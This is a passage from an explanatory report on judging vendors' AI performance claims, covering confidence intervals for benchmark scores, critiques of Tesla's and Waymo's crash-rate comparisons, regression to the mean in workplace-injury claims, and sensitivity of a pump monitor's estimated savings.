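The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are their scores, and *s̄* is the average score. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. When Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in many languages. It was only 1.10 times the usual one on RACE-H, another reading test.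 The design effect is the square of this factor, about 9.3 for DROP, so DROP gave less than a ninth of the information that the same number of independent questions would give.

Clustered standard errors work best with many groups, and eight bearings are too few for a dependable estimate. They also correct only for the grouping the researcher specifies. If every recording came from one rig, no calculation on those recordings can show how much results vary between rigs.

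### Cross-validation intervals that are too narrow

Researchers with little data often use the five-fold cross-validation described earlier. They commonly calculate the margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the five scores by √5 and multiplying by 1.96. Roth examined intervals of this kind for AUROC on more than 1,800 datasets. For each dataset, Roth withheld half of the rows, calculated the interval from the other half, and checked whether it contained the score on the withheld rows. The nominal 95% intervals contained that score only 55% of the time. The result was nearly the same for three types of model, and for small and large datasets.

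Part of the shortfall comes from the check itself, because the withheld half has about as much sampling error as the half that produced the interval. The difference between two equally noisy scores has √2 times the standard error of either one, so even a correct 95% interval would contain the withheld score only about 83% of the time. More data would not change this, because both errors would shrink in the same proportion.

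The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for a standard deviation estimated from five numbers. Using the *t* distribution, which allows for this, raised coverage to 70%. Leaving out the division by √5 makes the interval more than twice as wide, and in a second comparison this raised coverage to about 87%. Roth recommends this deliberately cautious version. A bootstrap, which repeats the cross-validation on resampled data, did worst for decision trees, with 22% coverage.

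Most of the remaining gap probably comes from dependence between the five scores. Each row serves as test data once and as training data four times, so an unusual row affects all five results. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the average error into three parts. With *n* rows in total and *m* in each fold:

variance = σ²/*n* + ((*m* − 1)/*n*) × ω + ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × γ

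Here σ² is the variance of the error on one row, ω is the covariance between errors on two rows in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. An interval computed from individual errors treats ω and γ as zero, while one computed from the five fold scores accounts for ω but still treats γ as zero.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run for every kind of data. An unbiased formula would have to combine products of pairs of errors, with total weights of 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n* for the three parts. These weights add up to 1, but each product also includes the square of the unknown average error, which cancels out only if the weights add up to 0. Repeating the procedure with different folds doesn't solve the problem, because it reuses the same rows. In their simulations, ignoring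 the dependence could bias the variance estimate by about as much as the variance itself.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give an example with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which matter. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the intended rate. They propose a form of nested cross-validation that repeats the procedure on many subsets of the data to estimate the missing variance. In many of their examples, this brought coverage close to the stated level. The nested version described earlier has a different purpose, which is to keep model selection out of the score.

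Bates and colleagues show that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many similar datasets better than it estimates the error of the specific model fitted to the data. But a plant buys one specific model. If the vendor scores that finished model on a separate test set, the usual confidence interval formula does apply, provided the test cases are independent.

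### Error bars for language models

Miller wrote in 2024 that most traditional question-and-answer tests of language models still lacked error bars, but did not count how many. One exception was the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models. Miller judged some of its intervals too narrow because they did not account for questions being grouped, and others too wide because they applied a formula for yes-or-no scores to partial scores. *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating such intervals, uses decades-old methods on the premise that evaluators have lacked convenient tools, not statistical theory.

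In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions the test could have included.

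These need different intervals. If the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from a model answering the same question differently on different attempts, and enough repeats can make that as small as the evaluator likes. Generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the test happened to include. Averaging *K* attempts at each of *n* questions gives a variance of

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

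In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Four attempts per question halve the variance of the average score compared with one attempt, but even unlimited attempts would leave a third of the single-attempt variance. Counting each attempt as a separate question would hide this limit and make the confidence interval too narrow.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, explains that the simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on a particular set of questions but not on similar questions. The guidance also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. These mixed models often gave narrower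 intervals for generalized accuracy when applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks, but they require more assumptions about the data.

These statistical models can also separate two kinds of variation that an average hides. A group of language models scored about 83% on both a set of reasoning questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, their answers to any given table question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An operator could check a pump monitor for the same two kinds of variation.

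Keller and colleagues define generalized accuracy as accuracy on items similar to those in the benchmark. For the plant, that means recordings like those in the test, so the intervals do not cover accuracy on unfamiliar pumps.

### Intervals that allow for a new site

An interval can take a new site into account only by using data from several sites or by making an assumption about how the new one differs. Results from several sites allow a prediction interval, which estimates where the score at one more site will fall. If *k* sites have an average score of *x̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, a simple version is

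*x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four US health systems. The average is 0.87, the standard deviation is 0.046, and *t* for four sites is 3.18. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.80 to 0.95, but the prediction interval for a fifth health system is 0.87 ± 0.16. Its upper end is above 1, which is impossible for an AUROC. Doing the calculation on log-odds, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, gives a range of 0.62 to 0.97.

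With hundreds of similar health systems, the confidence interval for the average would shrink almost to nothing. The prediction interval would still extend about 0.09 on each side of the average, because the systems themselves differ. The method assumes that the new site is like a random draw from the same population of sites, which here means hospitals that refit the model, as these four did. A hospital that doesn't refit the model breaks this assumption, and so does a vendor that publishes results only from its most successful customers.

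An operator who knows how the mix of inputs will change can reweight the test results. Suppose 90% of the vendor's 10,000 test cases came from pumps at normal load, where accuracy was 98%, and 10% from pumps at full load, where it was 88%. The overall score was 97%. If 60% of the plant's pumps run at full load, the expected accuracy there is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 88%, or 92%. This is the same as weighting each test case by its type's share of cases at the plant divided by that type's share of the test, which gives a weight of 6 for full-load cases and about 0.44 for normal-load cases.

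The margin grows from 0.33 points to about 1.2 because the estimate now relies heavily on 1,000 full-load cases. Survey statisticians often express this loss of precision with Kish's effective sample size, which here is about 2,650. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) cautions that Kish's measure reflects only the extra variance from unequal weights, while Meng's also counts the selection bias that remains. Reweighting removes the bias only if the monitor is as accurate at each load in the plant as it was in the test. It also needs test cases of every type the plant has, because weights can't correct for missing cases, such as pumps running at speeds that never appeared in the test.

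Conformal prediction puts the uncertainty on individual predictions instead of the overall score. For each pump it gives a set of possible answers, such as "healthy", "faulty" or both. A version with 95% coverage works as follows:

1. Run the finished model on *n* labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
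3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new pump, include every answer whose strangeness score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new pump is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined list. The set therefore contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is, but a poor model produces more sets that include both answers.

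The coverage guarantee fails if the data distribution shifts or if ten segments of one recording are treated as ten separate cases. Weighted versions of the method can handle a known change in the inputs, under the same assumptions as reweighting. The guarantee is also an average over all pumps, so at a plant with few faults, a system that labelled every pump "healthy" could meet it. Calibrating separately on faulty pumps fixes this, but the cut-off for 95% coverage then can't exclude anything until the plant has at least 19 confirmed faults, about a year's worth.

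A worst-case bound on accuracy can be calculated even when nobody knows how the plant's cases will differ from the test's. Suppose at most 10% of the plant's cases are unlike anything in the test, and the monitor has its test accuracy of 97% on the rest. If it gets all the unfamiliar cases wrong, its overall accuracy is at least 0.9 × 97%, or 87.3%. If it gets them all right, its overall accuracy is at most 97.3%. This range holds however the monitor performs on the unfamiliar cases, but it depends on the 10% figure, which can't be estimated from the test data.

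Another bound comes from assuming a limit on how much more common any type of case can be at the plant than in the test, where a type is defined by both the signal and the pump's true condition. If that limit is 6, as in the load example, the error rate at the plant is at most six times the test's 3%, so accuracy is at least 82%. Accuracy in that example was actually 92%, so this kind of bound can be well below the true figure. Neither calculation includes sampling error, which would widen the bounds slightly.

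An operator can also work backwards from the accuracy the plant needs. If that is 90%, the monitor will meet it in the worst case as long as no more than 7.2% of cases are unfamiliar, since 0.928 × 97% is 90%. An engineer who knows the pumps may find it easier to judge whether that limit is realistic than to guess the accuracy directly.

### Whether a sampling interval is still better than none

For small tests, an interval that covers only sampling error is clearly better than a bare percentage. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 faults has a true-positive rate of 90%, but the usual margin of error is about 13 points, which a buyer could not guess from the percentage alone. If the interval extends below the rate the plant needs, the test was too small to support the purchase, even if conditions at the plant match the test exactly.

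Intervals can also be used to compare products. When two monitors have been scored on the same pumps, Miller recommends calculating the interval from the difference between their scores on each pump, because both tend to do worse on the same ones. If the monitors have equal standard errors and their scores correlate at 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference compared with treating the tests as independent. The result still applies only to pumps like those in the test.

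The reply is weaker for large tests. With a million recordings, the interval around 97% is so narrow that it suggests near-certainty, but the five-point error from the change of site remains. A label such as "97% ± 0.3 points for new recordings from the same three rigs" would help readers more than extra decimal places, because staff at a plant with different pumps could see that the 0.3 points do not apply there.

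## Safety outcomes reported by the developer

Developers of automated cars often sum up safety in one ratio, such as "seven times safer than a human driver". A ratio like that compares two rates:

relative rate = (incidents / exposure) ÷ (baseline incidents / baseline exposure)

A developer that publishes its own safety figures decides which incidents to count, which miles or other activity to include (the exposure), and whom to compare itself with (the baseline, which stands for what would have happened without the AI system). Any of these decisions can change the ratio of the system's incident rate to the baseline rate several times over, even if every count is correct. Outsiders can check some claims about automated driving, because companies must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes many of the details.

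### Tesla's tenfold claim

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said a car using FSD was ten times safer.

Tesla claimed that its cars using driver assistance travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average US car. A Reuters investigation in May 2026, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that Tesla had compared two different kinds of crash. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which an airbag deployed. For the average US driver, it used federal data on crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag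 crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average car.

The comparison had other flaws, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer. For example, Tesla's data at the time combined FSD with Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025 and lowered its claim to about seven times safer, but it still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

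In a note on its method, Tesla says it chose the tow-away data because they were closest to its own category of major collisions. The main alternative, a broader federal sample of police-reported crashes, consists mostly of crashes with property damage only. But the tow-away data record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have selected only crashes in which they did. Its baseline instead counts every vehicle in a crash from which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, including cars that were driven away.

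The mismatch also affects Tesla's claim about minor collisions. Tesla did not count minor collisions across the US. It estimated them from its own manually driven cars:

US minor rate = US major rate × (Tesla minor collisions / Tesla major collisions)

If the US major rate is three times too high, the US minor rate is too. Tesla similarly used the pattern in its own fleet to split the US average between highways and other roads. It acknowledges that such assumptions could raise or lower the average. It also lists as a limitation that people do not report every crash to the police, so federal data understate how often human drivers crash, which makes Tesla look worse by comparison.

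The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking. Comparing Tesla's figures with different baselines shows how much this could matter. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports Tesla's February 2026 figure of 5.3 million miles per major collision for cars using FSD.

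| Baseline | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All US vehicles, as Tesla estimates them | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Dividing the 8.0 by Benedetti's correction factor of about three gives 2.7, which is close to the figure in the last row. However, the correction comes from older data.

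### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

The last row is the most useful comparison for someone deciding whether to switch FSD on, but it does not separate types of road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, does. In the first ten months of 2025, 63% of FSD miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles people drove manually in Teslas with active safety features.

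The table shows how many major collisions the manually driven cars would have had on FSD's mix of roads, calculated from the dashboard's counts.

| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions with FSD | Expected at the manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 | 142 | 257 |
| Arterial roads | 201 | 29 | 92 |
| Urban collector roads | 423 | 162 | 321 |
| Local roads | 82 | 49 | 82 |
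| Total | 1,912 | 382 | 752 |

The manual rate is 2.5 times the FSD rate without adjusting for roads, and 2.0 times (752/382) with the same mix of roads. Sampling error would put the adjusted ratio between about 1.8 and 2.2, so chance does not explain why the manual rate is higher.

Drivers' choices might make Tesla's FSD look safer than it is, because drivers decide when to use it and may switch it off in heavy traffic or bad weather. Suppose half the miles on a certain kind of road are easy, with 0.2 crashes per million miles, and half are hard, with 1.0. Manual driving, which covers nearly all the miles, averages about 0.6. If 90% of FSD miles are easy, its rate will be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.28, less than half the manual rate, even if FSD has no effect on safety. This example assumes a fivefold difference in risk and a strong preference for easy miles, and nobody outside Tesla has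 the data to say how realistic that is. Tesla warns that its comparison of FSD with manual driving does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and should not be read as showing cause and effect.

The FSD rate also measures the driver and the software together. If a driver grabs the wheel in time to prevent a crash that the software might have caused, the mile still counts as safe. The rate is a reasonable measure of supervised driving, but it does not show how the car would perform without a driver.

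Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting rule for driver assistance uses 30 seconds. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30, so the longer window will include some crashes that had little to do with FSD. The shorter window may miss a crash in which the driver took over from a bad manoeuvre six seconds earlier. Publishing the crash rate under both rules would show how much the choice of window changes it.

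Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data because the car was too badly damaged to send any. Automatic reporting can therefore miss some of the worst crashes, whatever window is used. This would affect manually driven Teslas too, so it biases the comparison among Teslas less than the comparison with federal data.

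The dashboard also reports that Tesla's engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in Europe with FSD and had no collisions "due to" FSD's performance. At the North American rate for manually driven Teslas, that distance would produce about 0.4 major and 1.2 minor collisions. A fleet with that rate would have about a 20% chance of recording no collisions, and excluding those that were not the system's fault would raise that chance.

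### The response to Tesla's figures

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA referred questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a further Reuters review, which found that Tesla had presented its self-published safety figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

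On June 16, 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA, objecting to the mismatch in crash types, the age of the comparison fleet, the five-second window and the missing data from damaged cars (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data, and wanted answers by July 6.

Tesla's headline claim has since grown. In November 2026, the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla.

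The same blog argues that FSD is getting worse, because Tesla's reports show fewer miles between collisions. Part of the decline could come from a change in where FSD is used. Non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If the collision rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, that shift alone would have raised the overall rate by about 7%.

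### Waymo's claim and an outside check

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver. In November 2025, Koopman quoted its claim that its cars have 79% fewer crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers. Waymo compares its airbag crashes with those of human drivers in the cities where it operates, and adjusts for the kinds of roads its cars use. It also publishes its mileage, so other researchers can calculate its crash rate themselves.

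*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports on driverless and supervised test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened off public roads, did not involve the automation or were not really crashes, as well as two with no usable description, which left 736.

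The companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers usually call the police only for something worse. To make the figures comparable, three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They did not rely only on repair costs or towing, because a light bump can break an expensive sensor and leave a driverless car unable to move. At least two researchers had to agree on each case, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that people would or might have reported 22% of the incidents.

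Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

This result depends heavily on the judgement about which incidents to count. The next table shows Waymo's driverless incident rate under three counting rules, each compared with the same human rate.

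| Incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Waymo reported, after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is misleading because it compares Waymo crashes that include scrapes and bumps with human crashes serious enough for a police report. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of all crashes go unreported. Doubling the human rate to allow for this would raise it to 8.1 per million, above the 7.4 for all crashes Waymo reported. This is only a rough check, since the crashes people don't report may not resemble the ones Waymo had to report.

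Human under-reporting therefore biases a simple comparison against Waymo. Coding the descriptions is meant to remove that bias but may not remove all of it. The researchers counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars, yet across all companies, the federal data recorded police involvement in only 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones. If the police never heard about some of the remaining cases, the fair count would be lower than 64.

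### How much 64 crashes can show

Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so the standard error of the logarithm of a count *n* is about 1/√*n*. For 64 crashes that is 0.125. The 95% range is found by dividing and multiplying 64 by *e*^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, which gives about 50 to 82 crashes. The human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes, so it adds almost no sampling error. Waymo's rate is therefore 60% to 75% lower than the human rate. Like the intervals in the previous section, this range covers only chance variation, not the judgements about which crashes to include.

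The ranges for single cities are much wider. Those below use exact Poisson limits on each city's count.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Crashes | Compared with human drivers | Sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

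The paper gives 3% for Austin because of rounding. With only two crashes in Austin, the car could be far safer than a human driver or several times more dangerous. The San Francisco result is favourable but barely statistically significant.

The mix of cities makes little difference to the result. It could have mattered because Phoenix, which had the highest human crash rate of the four cities, accounted for more than half of Waymo's miles but only 43% of the human miles. At each city's own human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, compared with 203 at the pooled rate. Waymo's actual total of 64 is 67% lower than 192.

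Differences within a city are harder to correct. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, describes an earlier study of another deployment in San Francisco. The human crash rate in that deployment's early test areas was below the county average, but the rate where it drove after its commercial launch was more than 30% above average. A baseline can therefore become too harsh or too lenient as a service expands.

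The injury figures have a different bias. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, but 31 of its 64 cars had nobody in them who could be hurt. Avoiding injuries this way is a benefit of removing the driver, but it does not show that the cars avoid collisions better.

### Why 79% and 68% are not rival estimates

Waymo's 79% refers to crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the 68% from IIHS refers to crashes that a person would probably report to the police. A system might be better at avoiding violent crashes than minor ones, so both figures could be correct for the same cars over the same miles. They also cover different periods. The 11-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much Waymo exaggerates, and neither figure confirms the exact size of the other.

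The IIHS study supports the direction of Waymo's claim, using a method that Waymo did not choose. But it relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the descriptions that the researchers coded, nearly all of which had some details redacted. The researchers limit their conclusion to the driverless cars they studied, so it does not cover Tesla's supervised system, where a human can prevent the software's mistakes, or another company's taxis.

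### What the federal crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how far their vehicles travel. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that it is impossible to know how often most companies' driverless cars crash, because only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes involving its driverless cars that a person would or might have reported. If the cars had covered 5 million miles, the rate would be 8.2 crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate. If they had covered 20 million, it would be about 2.1, or half the human rate. The federal data are not enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth.

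Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, which is separate from the supervised system it sells to drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) notes that the service began with human safety monitors in the cars. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared the service's crashes with Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers. This may repeat Tesla's mistake of comparing different kinds of crashes, but to Tesla's disadvantage. Tesla counts only collisions that deploy a restraint such as an airbag or change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h almost instantly, while federal reports can include gentler ones.

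Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles to September, or about 12 per million. That rate isn't comparable to Waymo's 1.28, because nobody has sorted Tesla's crashes by whether a person would have reported them. It isn't comparable to Waymo's 7.4 either, because NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025. A remote human operator was driving in a few of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, so it is unclear whether to count those against the software.

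NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, and it can serve that purpose without mileage data because a single report may reveal a dangerous fault. But companies now quote safety rates to customers and investors, and NHTSA does not collect the data it would need to check them. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. They also objected to redactions, writing that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its FSD crashes as confidential business information.

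Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, separate driverless from supervised miles, and use standard codes for damage. They warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Waymo's researchers also call for companies to publish mileage and give independent researchers access to data. Waymo has an interest in this because disclosure would expose its competitors more than itself, but the recommendation is still sound.

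### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have agreed on some basic rules for these comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for studies of how driverless vehicles have performed on the road. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The lead author works for Waymo, and the others include academics and employees of Waymo, Cruise, the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and insurers. Two of the three IIHS researchers also took part. Despite the industry's involvement, several of the recommendations make its products look worse.

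The most important requirement is that the data for automated cars and human drivers cover comparable crashes and exposure. Researchers can restrict both datasets to the same kind of crash, such as those with airbag deployments, or reweight the human data to match the roads the automated cars use. The units must match too. If 100 crashes over 100 million vehicle miles involve 180 vehicles, the rate is 1.0 crashes per million miles but 1.8 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the second figure is the right baseline. Using the first would make an average fleet look 80% worse than average.

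When the data are ambiguous, the checklist recommends trying several assumptions or choosing the one that makes the automated system look less safe. In one Waymo study, 48% of the company's reported crashes had an estimated change in speed below one mile an hour, so dropping them would nearly halve the count. Studies should report results with and without these crashes, along with statistical uncertainty and any other sources of error.

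Under the checklist's transparency items, researchers should name their data sources, describe the vehicles and conditions, document each step and state the study's limits. They should include a table showing how the automated and human miles differ, for example by road type or time of day. Under the checklist, they should also pose a specific research question and keep their conclusions within it. The claim "safer than a human" is not specific because it leaves out which crashes, roads or humans it covers.

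Two recommendations for presenting the result are to be cautious about using minor crashes to predict serious ones, because the causes can differ, and to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, the measure Tesla uses. An increase from 1 million to 2 million miles per crash prevents 0.5 crashes per million miles, while an equal increase from 5 million to 6 million prevents only about 0.03.

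The checklist mainly covers vehicles without a human driver. According to the checklist, having a person who can take over creates additional problems. A study of supervised driving that followed all 15 recommendations would still need to account for when drivers switched the system on and how often they had to take over.

### Claims of fewer workplace injuries

Vendors also sell AI systems meant to prevent injuries at work, such as cameras that warn when a forklift comes too close to someone, or wearable sensors that detect awkward lifting. Suppose a vendor tells a warehouse operator that its cameras cut injuries by 31%. The operator should ask about the same three parts of the rate. The injuries might be all those recorded or only those that kept someone off work. The exposure should be hours worked, including contractors' hours if their injuries are counted. The baseline is often the same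 site in the year before the cameras arrived, and this comparison can show a large reduction even if the cameras had no effect.

Suppose there are 100 equally dangerous warehouses, each averaging 10 injuries a year. By chance, some will have 6 in a given year and others 15. The operator naturally puts cameras in the 20 warehouses with the most injuries, which will average about 14.5 that year. Even if the cameras do nothing, injuries in those warehouses will fall by 31% the next year, to an average of 10, because their bad luck is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

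Real warehouses differ in how dangerous they are, so only part of a bad year is bad luck. If the sites' true averages have a mean of *m* and a variance of *V*, and yearly counts vary around them by chance, a good estimate for the following year is

expected injuries = *m* + *V*/(*V* + *m*) × (this year's injuries − *m*)

If underlying injury rates across warehouses have a mean of 10 a year and a variance of 9, a warehouse that had 20 injuries this year would have, on average, 10 + 9/19 × 10, or 14.7, next year. That is a fall of 26% with no new equipment. Using the average of several earlier years as the baseline would reduce the effect, because luck matters less over a longer period.

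A comparison group deals with regression to the mean more directly. The operator could take the 20 worst warehouses and install the cameras in ten of them chosen at random. Both groups will benefit equally from the regression. Suppose each group had 145 injuries in the first year, and in the second year the group without cameras had 100 and the group with cameras had 80. The vendor could report a fall of 45%, from 145 to 80, but the cameras' estimated effect is the 20% difference between 100 and 80. That estimate is also uncertain, because the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/80 + 1/100), or 0.15, which gives a 95% range from 40% fewer injuries to 7% more. The operator would need more warehouses or more years of data to be confident that the cameras help.

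Under-reporting can distort the comparison even with a good control group. If workers report 80% of injuries before the cameras arrive but only 60% afterwards, perhaps because they fear the footage will be used to blame them, recorded injuries will fall by 25% with no change in safety. Cameras could also reveal injuries that nobody used to report, making a useful system appear harmful. Injuries that need hospital treatment are a better measure because they are harder to hide, as are car crashes that set off an airbag. But these injuries are also rarer, so it takes longer to record enough of them.

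Some vendors may prefer to count near misses or unsafe movements, which are far more common than injuries. These counts can give early warning, but a large fall in them does not necessarily bring an equal fall in harm. On Tesla's dashboard, automatic emergency braking was 74% to 84% less frequent with FSD than with manual driving, depending on the road, while major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent. If the same camera issues the warnings and counts the unsafe events, a software update that makes it less sensitive would lower the count. The operator should keep its own injury records, using the same definitions before and after installation, and compare them with hours worked at every site, including sites the vendor omits from its marketing.

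## Cost savings measured in one scenario

A saving is the difference between what an operator spent and what it would have spent without the AI system. Meters and invoices record only actual spending. Someone has to estimate what the operator would have spent, called the baseline, and a high estimate makes the saving look larger.

### Net savings on a thousand pumps

For a fault detector, the yearly saving is

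net saving = faults caught × avoided cost per fault − false alarms × cost per inspection − cost of the system

Suppose catching a failing pump early saves the plant $40,000, inspecting a healthy pump after a false alarm costs $1,000, and the monitor costs $150,000 a year. In the vendor's study, the monitor caught 95% of faults and raised false alarms on 1% of healthy pumps. With 20 faulty pumps out of 1,000, those rates give an accuracy of about 99%. The table compares the study's rates with worse ones the plant might get in use, and then with those same worse rates at a plant with half as many faults.

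| | Study's rates, 2% faulty | Worse rates, 2% faulty | Worse rates, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults caught | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Faults caught | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Avoided cost | $760,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Inspections after false alarms | $9,800 | $196,000 | $198,000 |
| System | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Net saving | $600,200 | $134,000 | −$108,000 |

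The monitor performs equally well in the last two columns, yet one plant saves money with it and the other loses money. The next table starts from the study's rates and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Net saving | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many faults | $220,100 | $380,100 |
| Half the avoided cost per fault | $220,200 | $380,000 |
| 60% of faults caught instead of 95% | $320,200 | $280,000 |
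| 20% false alarms instead of 1% | $414,000 | $186,200 |
| System costs twice as much | $450,200 | $150,000 |
| Each inspection costs twice as much | $590,400 | $9,800 |

The estimated saving depends most on the number of faults and the money saved on each one, and an accuracy study measures neither at the operator's site. The price of an inspection hardly matters here because the plant checks its pumps once a year. If it checked them weekly at the same false-positive rate, it would get about 510 false alarms a year, and the saving would fall to roughly $90,000 to $100,000, depending on how many pumps were faulty at a time.

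The $40,000 figure is also correct only if, without the monitor, each of those pumps would have run until it broke. If technicians on their usual rounds would have found half of the faults in time anyway, the monitor saves an average of only $20,000 per fault caught. At the study's rates the plant would still save $220,200, but at the worse rates it would lose $106,000.

### A percentage from a maintenance guide

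A vendor can report a larger saving by comparing its product with running machines until they break. A US Department of Energy guide estimates that this approach costs $18 per horsepower of machinery per year, compared with $13 for preventive maintenance, which follows a calendar, and $9 for predictive maintenance, which follows the machine's measured condition. On these figures, predictive maintenance saves 50% compared with running to failure, but 31% compared with preventive maintenance.

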